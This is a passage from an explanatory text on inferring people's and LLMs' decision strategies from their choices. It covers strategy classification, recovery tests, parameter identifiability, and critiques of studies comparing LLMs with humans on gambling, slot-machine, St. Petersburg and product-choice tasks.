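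| Tallying | 17 of 20 | 0.15 | 223 |
| Weights 4, 3, 2 | 35 of 40 | 0.125 | 313,000 |

Weighted adding fits the choices better than tallying by a factor of about 1,400. The two have similar error rates, but tallying leaves half of the choices unexplained.

Platzer and Bröder accepted the winning strategy only if its error rate was below 0.40, and otherwise classified the student as guessing. If two strategies had the same likelihood, they left the student unclassified. Of the 67 students, they classified 34 as using take-the-best, 24 as using tallying or weighted adding, and 6 as guessing, and left 3 unclassified. The method can only choose among the strategies the researcher supplies, so the winning strategy may still be a poor description.

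A recovery test shows how far to trust the labels. Researchers simulate agents whose strategies are known, classify their choices and count the correct labels. They run similar tests on numerical parameters such as learning rates. Suppose simulated customers face the same 40 choices and make mistakes on 10% of them. The method correctly labels about 99% of those who use weights of 4, 3 and 2, and about 95% of talliers. It labels almost everyone who uses weights of 4, 2 and 1 as using take-the-best.

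Customers who flip a coin every time are harder to detect. The method assigns a strategy to about 23% of them, most often tallying. Tallying makes definite predictions for only 20 of the choices, and a coin is more likely to match at least 13 out of 20 predictions (13%) than at least 25 out of 40 (8%).

### Strategies in political choices

In the murder case, the experimenters decided which clues mattered most. When people choose a candidate or a policy according to their own preferences, the researcher doesn't know their priorities beforehand and has to infer both the priorities and the strategy from the same choices. Banavar and Bansak (2026), in *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice*, do this with a Bayesian model that estimates which version of every attribute each person favours, how much weight each attribute gets, and the probability of each strategy. The possible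 strategies are take-the-best, tallying, weighted adding and guessing.

They applied the model to conjoint experiments, surveys where people choose between two profiles whose attributes vary at random. In the first experiment, 1,964 American adults chose between two immigrants to admit, two Senate primary candidates, and two climate policies, 30 times each. Every attribute had two possible values. For 960 people the profiles differed on every attribute, and for the other 1,004 they matched on one to three attributes. The table gives the average share of people in each category.

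| Strategy | Without ties | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 54% | 45% |
| Tallying | 14% | 13% |
| Weighted adding | 30% | 40% |
| Guessing | 2% | 2% |

Take-the-best was the most common classification in all three domains. It was also the most common in a second experiment with 1,798 people, although it became less common when participants had to rate each profile before choosing. Personal characteristics predicted little about how people were classified. Older people were slightly more likely to be classified as using take-the-best, but this result remained significant after correction for multiple tests in only two of twelve analyses.

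Banavar and Bansak tested the model on simulated people. When these people made no mistakes, the model correctly labelled almost all users of take-the-best and tallying. For weighted adding with reasonably balanced weights, it was right 93% of the time without ties and 69% with them. It labelled weighted adding as take-the-best if the weights were very unequal, and as tallying if they were equal. It also labelled most simulated guessers as talliers, so the true share of guessers is probably higher than 2% and that of talliers lower than 14%.

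These limits complicate the comparison between the two conditions. Ties may have encouraged people to consider more attributes, as Banavar and Bansak suggest, but a voter could also move from one row of the table to another without changing procedure. For example, a voter who always adds up weights of 8, 3, 2 and 2 chooses exactly as take-the-best would when every attribute differs, because the first outweighs the other three together. If the first attribute ties and the second opposes the last two, the voter goes with the last two, while take-the-best goes with the second.

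Banavar and Bansak use response times to address this. Without ties, people classified as weighted adders took longest, followed by talliers, users of take-the-best and guessers, which matches the effort each strategy should require. Response times with ties differed significantly from those without ties only in the take-the-best group. Ties should slow only this strategy, because its users sometimes have to consider a second or third attribute. If the model had merely moved voters like the one above between categories, the weighted adders' times should have changed as well. The take-the-best times also showed no sign of two separate peaks, which might have appeared if the group mixed quick and slow procedures.

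The order of the times is good evidence that the labels reflect something about the process. It also suggests that most of the talliers weren't clicking at random, since random clickers should have been among the fastest. The other two arguments are weaker. A non-significant change in the other groups' times doesn't establish that those times stayed the same. A single peak doesn't rule out a mixture either, because two equally common bell curves of the same width merge into one peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. It seems likely that many people classified under take-the-best did consult less information, but we can't tell how many from the times.

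At the end, Banavar and Bansak asked people how much weight they had given each attribute. People's choices implied that some of them weighted the most important attributes very heavily while others almost ignored them, but the self-ratings did not show this split. Banavar and Bansak take the discrepancy as a sign that people have trouble saying how much each factor influenced them.

The experiment also tested whether people keep to one strategy. Two thirds of participants without ties, and 76% with ties, had different most probable strategies in different domains. Banavar and Bansak conclude that a strategy is not a fixed personal characteristic. They may be right, but misclassification must account for some of the changes. In their simulations with 10% noise, the model correctly labelled take-the-best and tallying 89% of the time. Someone who used one of these strategies throughout would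 have about a 70% chance (0.89³) of getting the correct label in all three domains, and would otherwise appear to have changed. The model correctly labelled balanced weighted adding 71.5% of the time at the same noise level, so about 60% of people who always used it would appear to change. Someone who always used weighted adding might also get different labels because they had one overriding concern about candidates but several moderate ones about climate policy.

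### Mixtures and switches

Average choice rates can hide differences in people's strategies. Surveys regularly find that respondents prefer refugees to economic migrants and skilled migrants to unskilled ones. These averages suggest a typical respondent who cares about both attributes, but they could also arise if half of the respondents decided by refugee status and considered skills only to break ties, while the other half did the reverse. The two groups would disagree only when choosing between an unskilled refugee and a skilled economic migrant, and each option would then get 50% of the choices.

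A population of talliers would produce the same rates, because each tallier would guess when the two attributes conflict. Telling the two populations apart therefore requires individual records rather than group averages. Over ten such conflicts, each member of the mixed population chooses the same side every time, whereas a tallier usually chooses each side at least once. Banavar and Bansak's results favour the explanation that some people decide mainly on humanitarian grounds and others mainly on skills.

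A single person may also use several strategies within one task. In *Older adults select different but not simpler strategies than younger adults*, Bolenz and Pachur (2024) reanalysed choices between gambles by 60 younger and 62 older adults. In their model, each person has a toolbox drawn from eleven strategies and picks the one that offers the best balance of payoff and mental effort for each problem. The estimated toolboxes held about three strategies in both age groups. Older adults relied more on rules that use only the possible outcomes, while younger adults relied more on rules that tend to use probabilities too. The average strategy required about 15 mental operations in both groups, so the study found no sign that older adults used simpler strategies. The model's simulated choices matched the real ones only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so its account of any one person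 is uncertain.

Response times can be used to test for a mixture of strategies without listing the strategies. Suppose a share *p* of responses comes from a process whose times have density *a*(*t*), and the rest from one with density *b*(*t*). The overall density is *p* × *a*(*t*) + (1 − *p*) × *b*(*t*). Wherever *a*(*t*) equals *b*(*t*), the overall density is the same for every *p*. So if three experimental conditions differ only in *p*, their density curves should all cross at the same point. Couto, Lebreton and van Maanen (2023), in *Specificity and sensitivity of the fixed-point test for binary mixture distributions*, report that such tests have supported mixtures in task switching and economic choice, but not when people trade accuracy for speed. The test fails if a condition also changes how long either process takes.

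To find out when an agent switches strategies, a researcher has to follow its choices one at a time. Maggi, Hock and colleagues (2024) describe a method for this in *Tracking subjects' strategies in behavioural choice experiments at trial resolution*. For each candidate strategy, the researcher keeps a total for choices that fit it and another for choices that don't. After every trial, the researcher multiplies both totals by 0.9, then adds 1 to the total that matches the latest choice. If the researcher starts with no preference for or against a strategy, the best estimate of the probability that the agent is using it is the total for fitting choices divided by the sum of both totals.

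The shrinking lets the method detect a switch. If a rat turns left 100 times and then always turns right, "go right" would overtake "go left" only after 101 right turns without shrinking. With shrinking, the total for "go left" never exceeds 10, and "go right" takes the lead after seven right turns. Maggi and colleagues simulated an agent that changed strategy every 100 trials. With suitable shrinking, the method detected each switch within ten trials, but without shrinking it detected none. They also followed a real rat that kept turning right for over 100 trials after the rewarded rule changed from choosing the right arm of a maze to choosing the lit arm.

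A short memory makes the estimates fluctuate. If the totals for and against "go left" start out equal, five left turns in a row raise the estimate for that strategy from 50% to about 70%, and a rat turning at random would produce such a run once in 32 attempts on average. Each choice also counts in favour of every strategy it fits. A left turn towards a light supports both "go left" and "go to the light", so the researcher has to wait for a trial with the light on the right to tell them apart.

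## Fitting learning and risk models to people and AI models

A label such as take-the-best assigns a player to one of a few strategies. In many comparisons of people with AI models, researchers instead use the same equations for every player and estimate the numbers, or parameters, that best fit each player's choices. If a person's parameters differ from a model's, researchers often infer that the two decide differently.

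For the game with two slot machines, a simple learning model gives the player an estimate *Q* of what each machine is worth, starting at 0. When a machine pays *r* points (1 for a win and 0 for a loss), the player updates the estimate for that machine:

new *Q* = old *Q* + *α*(*ρr* − old *Q*).

Here *α* is again the learning rate, and the reward sensitivity *ρ* is how much a point matters to the player. A choice rule then turns the two estimates into the probability of playing the left machine:

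*P*(left) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*β*(*Q*₁ − *Q*₂))),

where *Q*₁ is the estimate for the left machine and *Q*₂ the estimate for the right one. The choice consistency *β* is 0 for a player who flips a coin, and large for one who nearly always plays the machine with the higher estimate.

Suppose a player goes left and wins, goes left again and loses, goes right and loses, and then goes left. Suppose also that *ρ* = 1, *β* = 2 and the learning rate *α* = 0.5. The first choice has probability 0.5. The win raises the left estimate to 0.5, so the second choice has probability 0.73. The loss lowers that estimate to 0.25, so the move to the right has probability 0.38 and the return to the left 0.62. The likelihood of the whole record is the product of these four probabilities, about 0.086. With *α* = 0.1 the likelihood is 0.068, so 0.5 fits slightly better. Fitting a model means searching for the parameter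 values with the highest likelihood, usually over hundreds of choices. Bayesian versions return a range of plausible values. Hierarchical ones also estimate the whole group at once, which pulls each individual's values towards the group average.

### Parameters that choices cannot separate

Some parameters cannot be estimated separately, however long the record is. For example, suppose one player has a reward sensitivity *ρ* of 3 and a choice consistency *β* of 2, and another has a sensitivity of 1 and a consistency of 6. Both have a learning rate of 0.5, and both win on their first trial at the left machine. The first player's estimate rises to 1.5 and the second's to 0.5. The choice rule multiplies these by 2 and 6, which gives 3 in both cases, so each player returns to the left machine with probability 0.95. The same holds on every later trial, because *ρ* multiplies every estimate and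 *β* multiplies every difference between estimates, so only the product *ρβ* affects the choices.

The first player cares a lot about points and chooses rather carelessly, while the second cares less and chooses carefully. This apparent psychological difference could not be detected from any record of choices in this game. Researchers usually avoid the problem by fixing *ρ* at 1, so the choice consistency they report is actually the product of *ρ* and consistency.

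Other parameters can be separated in principle but not in practice. If a player guesses on every trial, the learning rate has no effect on the choices, so all learning rates fit equally well. If a player's choices are nearly random, the best-fitting learning rate will be mostly noise.

### Recovery tests and simulations

A recovery test on players simulated with known parameter values detects both problems. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) recommends this test together with model recovery, which checks whether fitting identifies the model that generated each simulated record.

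Recovery tests use artificial players who follow one of the candidate models, so they can't show whether real players do. Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin argued in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling* (2017) that researchers should check this by simulating the fitted model playing the game and seeing whether it reproduces the behaviour they want to explain. A model can predict choices better than its rivals and still not reproduce that behaviour.

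For example, the win-stay, lose-shift player from the slot-machine game repeats 68% of its choices and plays the better machine 80% of the time. A model whose only rule is "repeat the last choice with probability 0.68" gives a typical record of 100 choices more than 700 times the probability that random guessing does. When the model plays by itself, however, it chooses the better machine only half of the time, because its rule favors neither machine. It predicted well only because the researcher supplied the real player's last choice on every trial, and that choice was usually a good one.

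### Gambling and card-sorting tasks

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five LLMs with 360 people, mostly students, on three standard tasks (120 people per task). The LLMs were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw 80 times from four decks of cards. Decks A and B pay more per card but carry penalties that make them worse in the long run. Decks C and D have equal long-run payoffs, but D's penalties are rarer and larger. All five LLMs chose C and D significantly more often than people did. The table shows the last ten draws.

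| Player | Deck C | Deck D | Either good deck |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32% | 29% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 44% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40% | 57% | 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9% | 88% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | 39% | 97% |
| o4-mini | 80% | 15% | 96% |

Claude and o4-mini chose good decks about equally often, but one drew mostly from D and the other mostly from C. Expected payoffs can't be used to detect this difference. Li and colleagues conclude that LLMs are more sensitive than people to how often penalties occur. If so, the direction of that sensitivity differs among the models, since two of the five preferred the deck with more frequent penalties. People's even split between C and D is also hard to interpret, because it would result whether each person alternated between the decks or half of them settled on each.

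The researchers then fitted a learning model in which a deck's value after each draw is *A* times its previous value, plus the utility of the new outcome if the player drew from that deck. *A* averaged 0.71 for people and between 0.86 and 0.99 for the LLMs. Li and colleagues call *A* the learning rate, but a high value here preserves old outcomes, whereas a high learning rate in the slot-machine model makes them fade quickly. An outcome from ten draws ago keeps 3% of its weight for the average person, 21% for GPT-4o and 80% for DeepSeek-R1. Under this equation, people weigh recent and past outcomes less evenly than LLMs do, although the paper describes the opposite.

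The LLMs' longer memory may also come from how the results were displayed. On every draw, the LLMs' prompt listed all their earlier choices and outcomes, while people saw each result on its own page with a running total. A fairer comparison would give people the same list, following Firestone's advice to match conditions before comparing abilities.

A different learning model would have produced a different set of parameters to compare. In *Value Sensitivity and Outcome Integration*, Zhang, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied people and LLMs on the same task with a model that adds a term for exploring the decks in sequence.

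### Repeated runs of one LLM

Li and colleagues compared the estimates for 120 people with those for 120 runs of each LLM. GPT-4o had a higher average *A* than people did, and the difference was highly significant, with a Cohen's *d* of 1.7. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation, here pooled across the two groups. The standard deviation was 0.126 among people but only 0.0015 among GPT-4o runs, so pooling makes the difference look larger. Using the standard deviation among people alone, the GPT-4o average is 1.2 standard deviations above the human average. The person had the higher value in about 12% of all pairings of a person with a GPT-4o run.

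Running GPT-4o 120 times is more like testing one person 120 times, with their memory wiped after each test, than like testing 120 people. The extra runs help estimate more precisely how GPT-4o behaves with that prompt, but they add no evidence about LLMs in general, for which the sample is five models, two of them from the same company. With enough repeated tests of one person, a statistically significant difference from the human average could be found for anyone who isn't exactly average.

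Some of the other differences are too large for this objection to apply. In the same model, outcome sensitivity, the exponent that turns points into utility, averaged 0.32 for people and between 0.82 and 0.95 for the LLMs. Every person's estimate was below that of every run of every LLM. Whether this reflects a difference in how people and LLMs decide depends on how well the model describes both groups.

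### When the model does not fit

The Cambridge Gambling Task shows how a poorly fitting model can mislead. Players see ten boxes, some red and some blue, and bet 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% of their points on the colour of the box that hides a coin. Human players bet little when the colours were split 6:4 and more as the odds improved. The LLMs' bets varied less with the odds. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% at every ratio, while Gemini typically bet less than 30%.

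Li and colleagues fitted a model in which a player with no preference between the colours picks red with probability *r*^*α*/(*r*^*α* + (1 − *r*)^*α*), where *r* is the share of red boxes. The same probability determines the bet. The average *α* was 2.9 for people and between 4.3 and 5.0 for the LLMs. The researchers concluded that LLMs perceive likely events as more likely than they are.

However, they had capped *α* at 5. At 6:4, an *α* of 5 means picking the more likely colour 88% of the time, and the LLMs picked it almost every time, so the fitted values had to end up at or near the cap. An agent that judged the odds perfectly and always backed the more likely colour would get the same values. A high *α* could therefore mean either distorted perception or consistent choices, and we can't tell which from near-perfect choices of colour.

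The bets allow another check of the kind Palminteri and colleagues recommend. With Gemini's average parameters and the 100 points that players have at the start of each phase, the published equations predict an average bet at 6:4 of about 50% when blue is the more likely colour and 65% when red is. Gemini's actual bets were much lower. Its risk-aversion parameter was 692, against 6.4 for the median person, but replacing 692 with 6.4 in these equations changes its predicted average bet by less than one percentage point. The evidence that Gemini bet cautiously therefore comes from its actual bets, not from this parameter.

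In the third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, players match cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning after eight correct matches in a row. All the LLMs except DeepSeek-R1 outperformed people. People and DeepSeek-R1 made more errors at random than by sticking to the old rule, while the other four models did the reverse. This difference comes directly from the choices, so it doesn't depend on whether a fitted model is right. The fitted parameters are harder to interpret. Reward sensitivity averaged 0.9974 for people and 0.9997 for GPT-4o, and this small gap has a Cohen's *d* of nearly 19 because the estimates barely vary within each group.

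### Exploration at slot machines

A player with several slot machines has to decide when to try one that looks worse but might have improved. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) studies this choice in two tasks. In one, 45 people and several LLMs played short games with two machines. In the other, 31 people and the same LLMs played 300 rounds with four machines whose payoffs drifted over time.

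The main choice model has three parameters: choice consistency, a tendency to repeat the last choice, and a bonus for uncertainty. Players with a positive bonus favor machines whose current value is unclear, and players with a negative bonus avoid them. The table uses results for the four-machine task from Zhang and colleagues' *Online Appendix* to the paper. Regret is the total shortfall compared with always playing the best machine. The last column gives the probability that the fitted model typically assigned to the player's actual choice, compared with 25% for guessing.

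| Player | Regret | Fitted uncertainty bonus | Probability of actual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,509 | 0.88 | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,532 | −2.46 | 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini, without written reasoning | 3,599 | −7.98 | 94% |
| Upper confidence bound | 2,308 | −9.98 | 83% |

People and DeepSeek-R1 had almost the same regret, but their bonuses had opposite signs. The obvious interpretation is that people seek out uncertain machines and DeepSeek-R1 avoids them.

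The last row casts doubt on that interpretation. Upper confidence bound is a standard algorithm that adds a bonus for uncertainty to each machine's average. Its true bonus is therefore positive, but the fitted one is strongly negative. A likely reason is that the algorithm and the fitted model measure uncertainty differently. The algorithm averages all the payoffs it has seen, as if the machines never changed. The fitted model allows for drift, so a machine's uncertainty grows the longer it goes unplayed. An algorithm that settles on one machine for a long time then appears to avoid uncertainty, even though little uncertainty may remain by the algorithm's own measure.

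Zhang and colleagues also tested the model on simulated players in a game with two machines whose payoffs didn't drift. The fitted uncertainty bonus was positive for the upper confidence bound algorithm, as it should be. Another algorithm picks a machine at random on a set share of rounds and otherwise plays the one with the best average. It has no uncertainty bonus, but the fitted bonus ranged from −4.5 when it chose randomly on 10% of rounds to 27 when it did so on 90%. Choice consistency fell steadily as random choices became more frequent, as it was supposed to.

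The researchers also prove that their parameters are identifiable whenever the machines' values and uncertainties vary enough. This rules out cases where different parameter values predict the same choices, just as 3 × 2 and 1 × 6 give the same product. The proof doesn't cover players who don't follow the model. DeepSeek-R1's choices differ systematically from people's, since the same equations need different parameter values to fit them, but the sign of the bonus is weak evidence that DeepSeek-R1 avoids uncertainty.

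A good fit isn't always informative either. An agent that keeps returning to the same machine is easy to predict, and the model predicted GPT-4o-mini's choices best of all, although that agent's regret was more than twice that of people.

In the short games with two machines, agents with similar parameters sometimes earned different payoffs. The researchers used a second choice model for these games, with weights for the difference in value, the difference in uncertainty, and the difference in value relative to total uncertainty. In that order, the weights were 0.03, 0.14 and 0.88 for people, and 0.02, 0.15 and 0.72 for Gemini 2.0 Flash with written reasoning. Yet people's regret was 11.3 and Gemini's was 15.7. DeepSeek-V3 without written reasoning had a regret of 10.9, close to people's, but gave the difference in uncertainty a weight of about zero. These averages may hide relevant differences,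 since the weights varied far more among people than among the runs of either LLM.

### Risky choices

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 LLMs and 360 people three pairs of gambles. One pair offered a 33% chance of $100 or a 34% chance of $96, another an 80% chance of $5,000 or a certain $3,500, and the third a 10% chance of $7 or a 20% chance of $4. Each pair was also presented with losses instead of gains. Sometimes the LLMs and people saw the probabilities, and sometimes they saw only a list of past outcomes.

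The LLMs fell into two groups. The choice rates of reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that always maximises expected payoff. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1, the correlations were below 0.5. Neither group's choices were much like people's. The highest correlation between people and any of the leading commercial models was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

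To describe the choices in more detail, Ge and colleagues fitted versions of prospect theory, a psychological theory in which people value money on a curved scale and distort probabilities. A payoff *x* has the value *x*^*σ*, so a player is cautious about gains when *σ* is below 1 and risk-seeking when it is above 1. Another parameter, *γ*, describes how players weight probabilities. They give small probabilities too much weight when *γ* is below 1 and too little when it is above 1.

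In the standard version, a loss-aversion parameter multiplies the value of every loss, and a decisiveness parameter multiplies the difference in value between the two gambles. When all the outcomes are losses, only the product of the two parameters affects the choice, as with *ρ* and *β*. Ge and colleagues therefore preferred a version with one decisiveness parameter for gains and another for losses.

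The change greatly altered the estimates for people. The standard version gave *σ* = 0.04 and *γ* = 0.13 when people saw the probabilities, which would mean extreme caution and heavily distorted probabilities. The preferred version gave 0.87 and 0.79, close to the values for most of the leading LLMs, and the difference between people and LLMs appeared in decisiveness instead. Both versions fitted the same choices about equally well, so a claim that people distort probabilities more than LLMs do would depend on which version the researcher used.

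A further difficulty is that different parameter values can produce the same choices. This can explain why GPT-5.1's best-fitting *σ*, 0.87, fell outside its 95% confidence interval of 1.28 to 1.35. An agent with *σ* = 0.87 and *γ* = 0.81 that always takes the option it values more will choose the 33% chance of $100, the 80% chance of $5,000 and the 20% chance of $4. An agent with *σ* = 1.33 and *γ* = 1.16 will make the same choices, as will one that simply maximises its expected payoff. Yet the first set of values describes a cautious agent that overweights small probabilities, and the second describes a risk-seeking agent that underweights them. Three pairs of gambles aren't enough to distinguish these agents, and the more consistent an agent is, the less its choices reveal about how strongly it prefers one option. Ge and colleagues recommend reading their parameters as a summary of behaviour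 and not as a mechanism.

A low decisiveness value may indicate disagreement among people but inconsistency in an LLM. In the preferred version, the human value for losses was close to zero, the value for someone who picks at random. However, the researchers treated all 360 people as a single chooser, and the pooled choices would look just as random if half of them firmly preferred one gamble and half firmly preferred the other. An LLM's choice rates, in contrast, come from asking the same model repeatedly.

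### Aims and errors

All these models assume that the researcher knows what the player wants. In the box-betting task, that assumption affects whether people's bets count as mistakes. Li and colleagues define the best strategy as the one that maximises the expected score, which means betting 95% on the likelier colour every time. By that standard, people bet far too little at 6:4. But a player who bets 95% at those odds has a 40% chance of being left with a twentieth of their points. If the player instead wants to maximise the expected logarithm of the score, the best of the five bets on offer is 25% at 6:4 and 75% at 9:1. Daniel Bernoulli proposed this kind of aim to explain why people pay so little for the St. Petersburg gamble, whose expected payoff is infinite. People did bet low at 6:4 and raised their bets as the odds improved, so they may have been pursuing a different aim sensibly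 rather than failing to maximise their expected score.

Armstrong and Mindermann described the general version of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They treat behaviour as the result of a reward, which is what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. An agent that perfectly maximises a reward acts exactly like one that perfectly minimises the negative of that reward. A player who always picks the better slot machine may want points and be good at getting them, or may want to avoid points and be as bad as possible at avoiding them. The player may also want nothing and follow a fixed rule.

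The simple learning model contains the same ambiguity. A reward sensitivity of −3 and a choice consistency of −2 multiply to 6, so they predict the same choices as 3 and 2. Researchers normally allow only positive values, but they assume this restriction rather than learn it from the data.

Further testing, even with diagnostic items, can't separate the maximiser from the minimiser, because they agree in every possible task. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Adding two minus signs turns a description of the maximiser into one of the minimiser, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that such perverse accounts can be about as simple as any other.

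Most people would rightly dismiss the perverse accounts for a volunteer who is paid for points, but they would do so because of what they know about people and money, not because of the volunteer's choices. For an LLM, the corresponding assumption is that it pursues the goal in its instructions. The practical difficulty is in less extreme cases, such as the bets, where both accounts are plausible and a researcher who assumes the wrong aim will mistake competence for error.

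### Centaur and the limits of prediction

If fitted parameters are this fragile, we might instead judge a model only by how well it predicts human choices. The most ambitious attempt so far is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues presented in 2025 in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an LLM from Meta, on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Given a description of an experiment and everything a participant has seen and done so far, Centaur predicts the participant's next choice.

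In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of participants outside its training data better than established psychological models did. It also did well when the researchers changed a task's story or structure, or moved to a new kind of problem. Its success on new kinds of problems matters most for a claim about process, because two different rules can easily predict the same choices on one task by accident, and each additional task is another chance for their predictions to differ.

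Bowers and colleagues argued in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that good predictions don't make Centaur an account of how people think. They pointed to behaviour that no person could produce, such as recalling up to 256 digits. People typically manage about seven, so Centaur isn't using human short-term memory. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to give the same answer every time. Centaur often continued to predict what people had chosen under the original instructions, so it may have been relying more on patterns in the sequence of choices than on an understanding of the task.

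In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova and colleagues applied the simulation check to Centaur. They had it generate its own choices instead of predicting the next one in a person's record, and found that its behaviour diverged systematically from that of people, even though its predictions were accurate. The rule "repeat the last choice" fails in the same way at the slot machines. Centaur's divergence is the most serious objection to using it in place of human participants, because a simulated participant has no human record to predict from. Binz and colleagues had run their own simulations and found human-like results in several tasks, so Centaur doesn't fail the check in every task.

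The original paper also defends Centaur more modestly, as a measure of how predictable people are. Binz and colleagues used it this way in an experiment where people chose between two products based on expert ratings. An LLM, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and let the more reliable expert break ties. This rule predicted choices less accurately than Centaur, so the researchers looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted correctly and the rule had not. In many of these, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. The researchers replaced the strict order with a weighted average of the two considerations, and the new model predicted about as well as Centaur. Centaur's accuracy showed that the first rule could be improved, but the claim about how people decide came from the weighted-average model, whose steps other researchers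 can test.

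## Changing the task to test a proposed process

When two accounts of how a player decides predict the same behaviour, a researcher can try to distinguish them with a perturbation test, which changes the task in a way that affects only one account's predictions. Before running the altered task, the researcher states both proposed processes precisely and works out how behaviour should change under each.

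In the slot machine example, the matcher and the win-stay, lose-shift player both average 0.68 points per trial. Suppose the researcher secretly swaps the machines' odds. The matcher, who knows only which machine used to be better, keeps playing that machine on 80% of trials and now averages 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The win-stay, lose-shift player soon loses on that machine and switches. From the second trial after the swap, this player chooses the better machine 80% of the time and averages 0.68 again. Over the 20 trials after the swap, the expected totals are about 13 points for this player and 6 for the matcher.

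Suppose a real player's average stays at 0.68. Matching predicted a fall, so the result counts against either matching or an assumption behind the prediction. The researcher assumed that a matcher wouldn't notice the swap, but one who did could change favourites. A failed prediction can therefore eliminate an account once the researcher has checked such auxiliary assumptions. The result also supports win-stay, lose-shift, but it equally supports the learning model that uses only the latest outcome, because both predict the same choices. A successful prediction supports every account that makes it, and usually fewer accounts predict a particular number than predict that something will go up.

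### The St. Petersburg game

In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The chance that heads first appears on toss *n* is 1/2^*n*, and the payoff is then 2^*n* dollars, so each possible toss adds $1 to the expected payoff, which is therefore infinite. Yet people usually offer little to play, and someone who pays $10 has only a one in eight chance of making a profit.

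In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 LLMs for the most they would pay. They ran each model at two settings of temperature, which controls how random an LLM's output is. Twenty-five models gave finite bids at temperature 0, with a median of $20, and 26 did at temperature 0.7, with a median of $10. Most models therefore looked cautious, much as people do.

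At least two processes could produce such bids. Bernoulli's player maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth, and with $10,000 in hand would pay about $14. Another player might calculate the expected payoff, bid that amount if it is finite, and otherwise name some modest figure. Huang and colleagues separated these possibilities by stopping the game after 20 tosses and paying 2^20 dollars, about $1 million, if all 20 land tails. Each toss still adds $1 to the expected payoff, and the prize for 20 tails adds another:

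20 × 1 + (1/2^20) × 2^20 = 21.

Bernoulli's player would lower their bid by about a cent, while the other player would bid $21. At temperature 0, 25 of the 28 models fell into the category for bids of exactly $21, and 26 did at temperature 0.7. That category also includes infinite and impossible bids, but Huang and colleagues report that most models bid the limit itself.

The shortened game never pays more than the original and occasionally pays less, so nobody who prefers more money to less should bid more for it. At temperature 0.7, at least half of the finite bids for the original game were $10 or lower, so at least eleven models appear to have bid more for the shortened version. This inconsistency doesn't depend on any assumption about how people would respond.

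The bids fit the player who uses the expected payoff whenever it is finite. Another result supports this account. When the prompt asked for the expected value first, 23 models still gave finite bids for the original game, so their caution is unlikely to come from not knowing that the value is infinite. The account also predicts a bid of $41 if the game stops after 40 tosses, whereas Bernoulli's player would still offer about $14. Huang and colleagues tested only one stopping point.

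Their sample probably overstates how common this behaviour is among LLMs, because they excluded models that could not work out the expected value of the original game, including Llama 3 70B and Gemma 2 27B. Such models would have been less likely to bid $21.

Huang and colleagues also changed how often the player could play, how much money the player had, and the player's job. The table shows how they labelled the responses, with results at temperature 0.

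| Change | Response labelled human-like | Mathematical extreme | Models at the extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game stops after 20 tosses | Lower bid than for the original | $21 | 25 of 28 |
| 100 plays with $10,000 | Higher bid than for one play with $100, but below $100 | $100 per play | 15 of 28 |
| $100 or $10,000 to spend | Higher bid with $10,000, but not all of it | Everything | 13 of 28 |
| Produce sorter, nurse or IT manager | Bids that rise with typical pay | Infinite bid | 0 of 28 |

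Only five models gave the human-like response to the change in money, and only four to the change in job. Huang and colleagues based their standard for "human-like" on earlier research and, as they acknowledge, did not give people the same prompts. Some of the resulting labels are doubtful. Bernoulli's player, bidding in whole dollars, would offer the same amount for the shortened game as for the original and so would not count as human-like. The test of repeated play also changes the player's money from $100 to $10,000, which alone would raise this player's bid for a single play from about $8 to $14. In the job test, a model that bids the same in every job may be behaving as people would, because earlier research links tolerance for risk to income, and telling a model that it is a nurse doesn't specify how much money it has.

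### Price and quality in product choices

In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) tested a more detailed theory of human choice, by Bordalo and colleagues, on 12 LLMs. According to the theory, a shopper first decides what kind of purchase they are making by comparing it with similar ones in memory. The shopper then values the product at *α*_Q × quality − *α*_P × price, with weights that depend on the kind of purchase. Quality gets more weight for a treat, and price gets more for a routine purchase.

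Each question in the study offers a standard and a premium version of one of 100 products. A short cue before the question suggests either a treat (the shopper has just earned a small reward) or a routine purchase (there is no special occasion). There are five pairs of these cues and a neutral version. In further questions, Sun and colleagues raised the premium price to as much as double or slightly changed the description of the premium product's quality, for a total of about 140,000 questions.

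All 12 models chose the premium product more often after a treat cue than after a routine one, and on average more than twice as often. The theory predicts this shift, and people show it too. But the cue might just push the model towards the premium product without changing how much price or quality matters. The following made-up choice rates show how raising the price can distinguish these explanations.

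| Cue and account | Premium chosen at original price | Premium chosen at double price |
|---|---|---|
| Routine cue | 50% | 20% |
| Treat cue, constant push | 73% | 40% |
| Treat cue, less weight on price | 73% | 58% |

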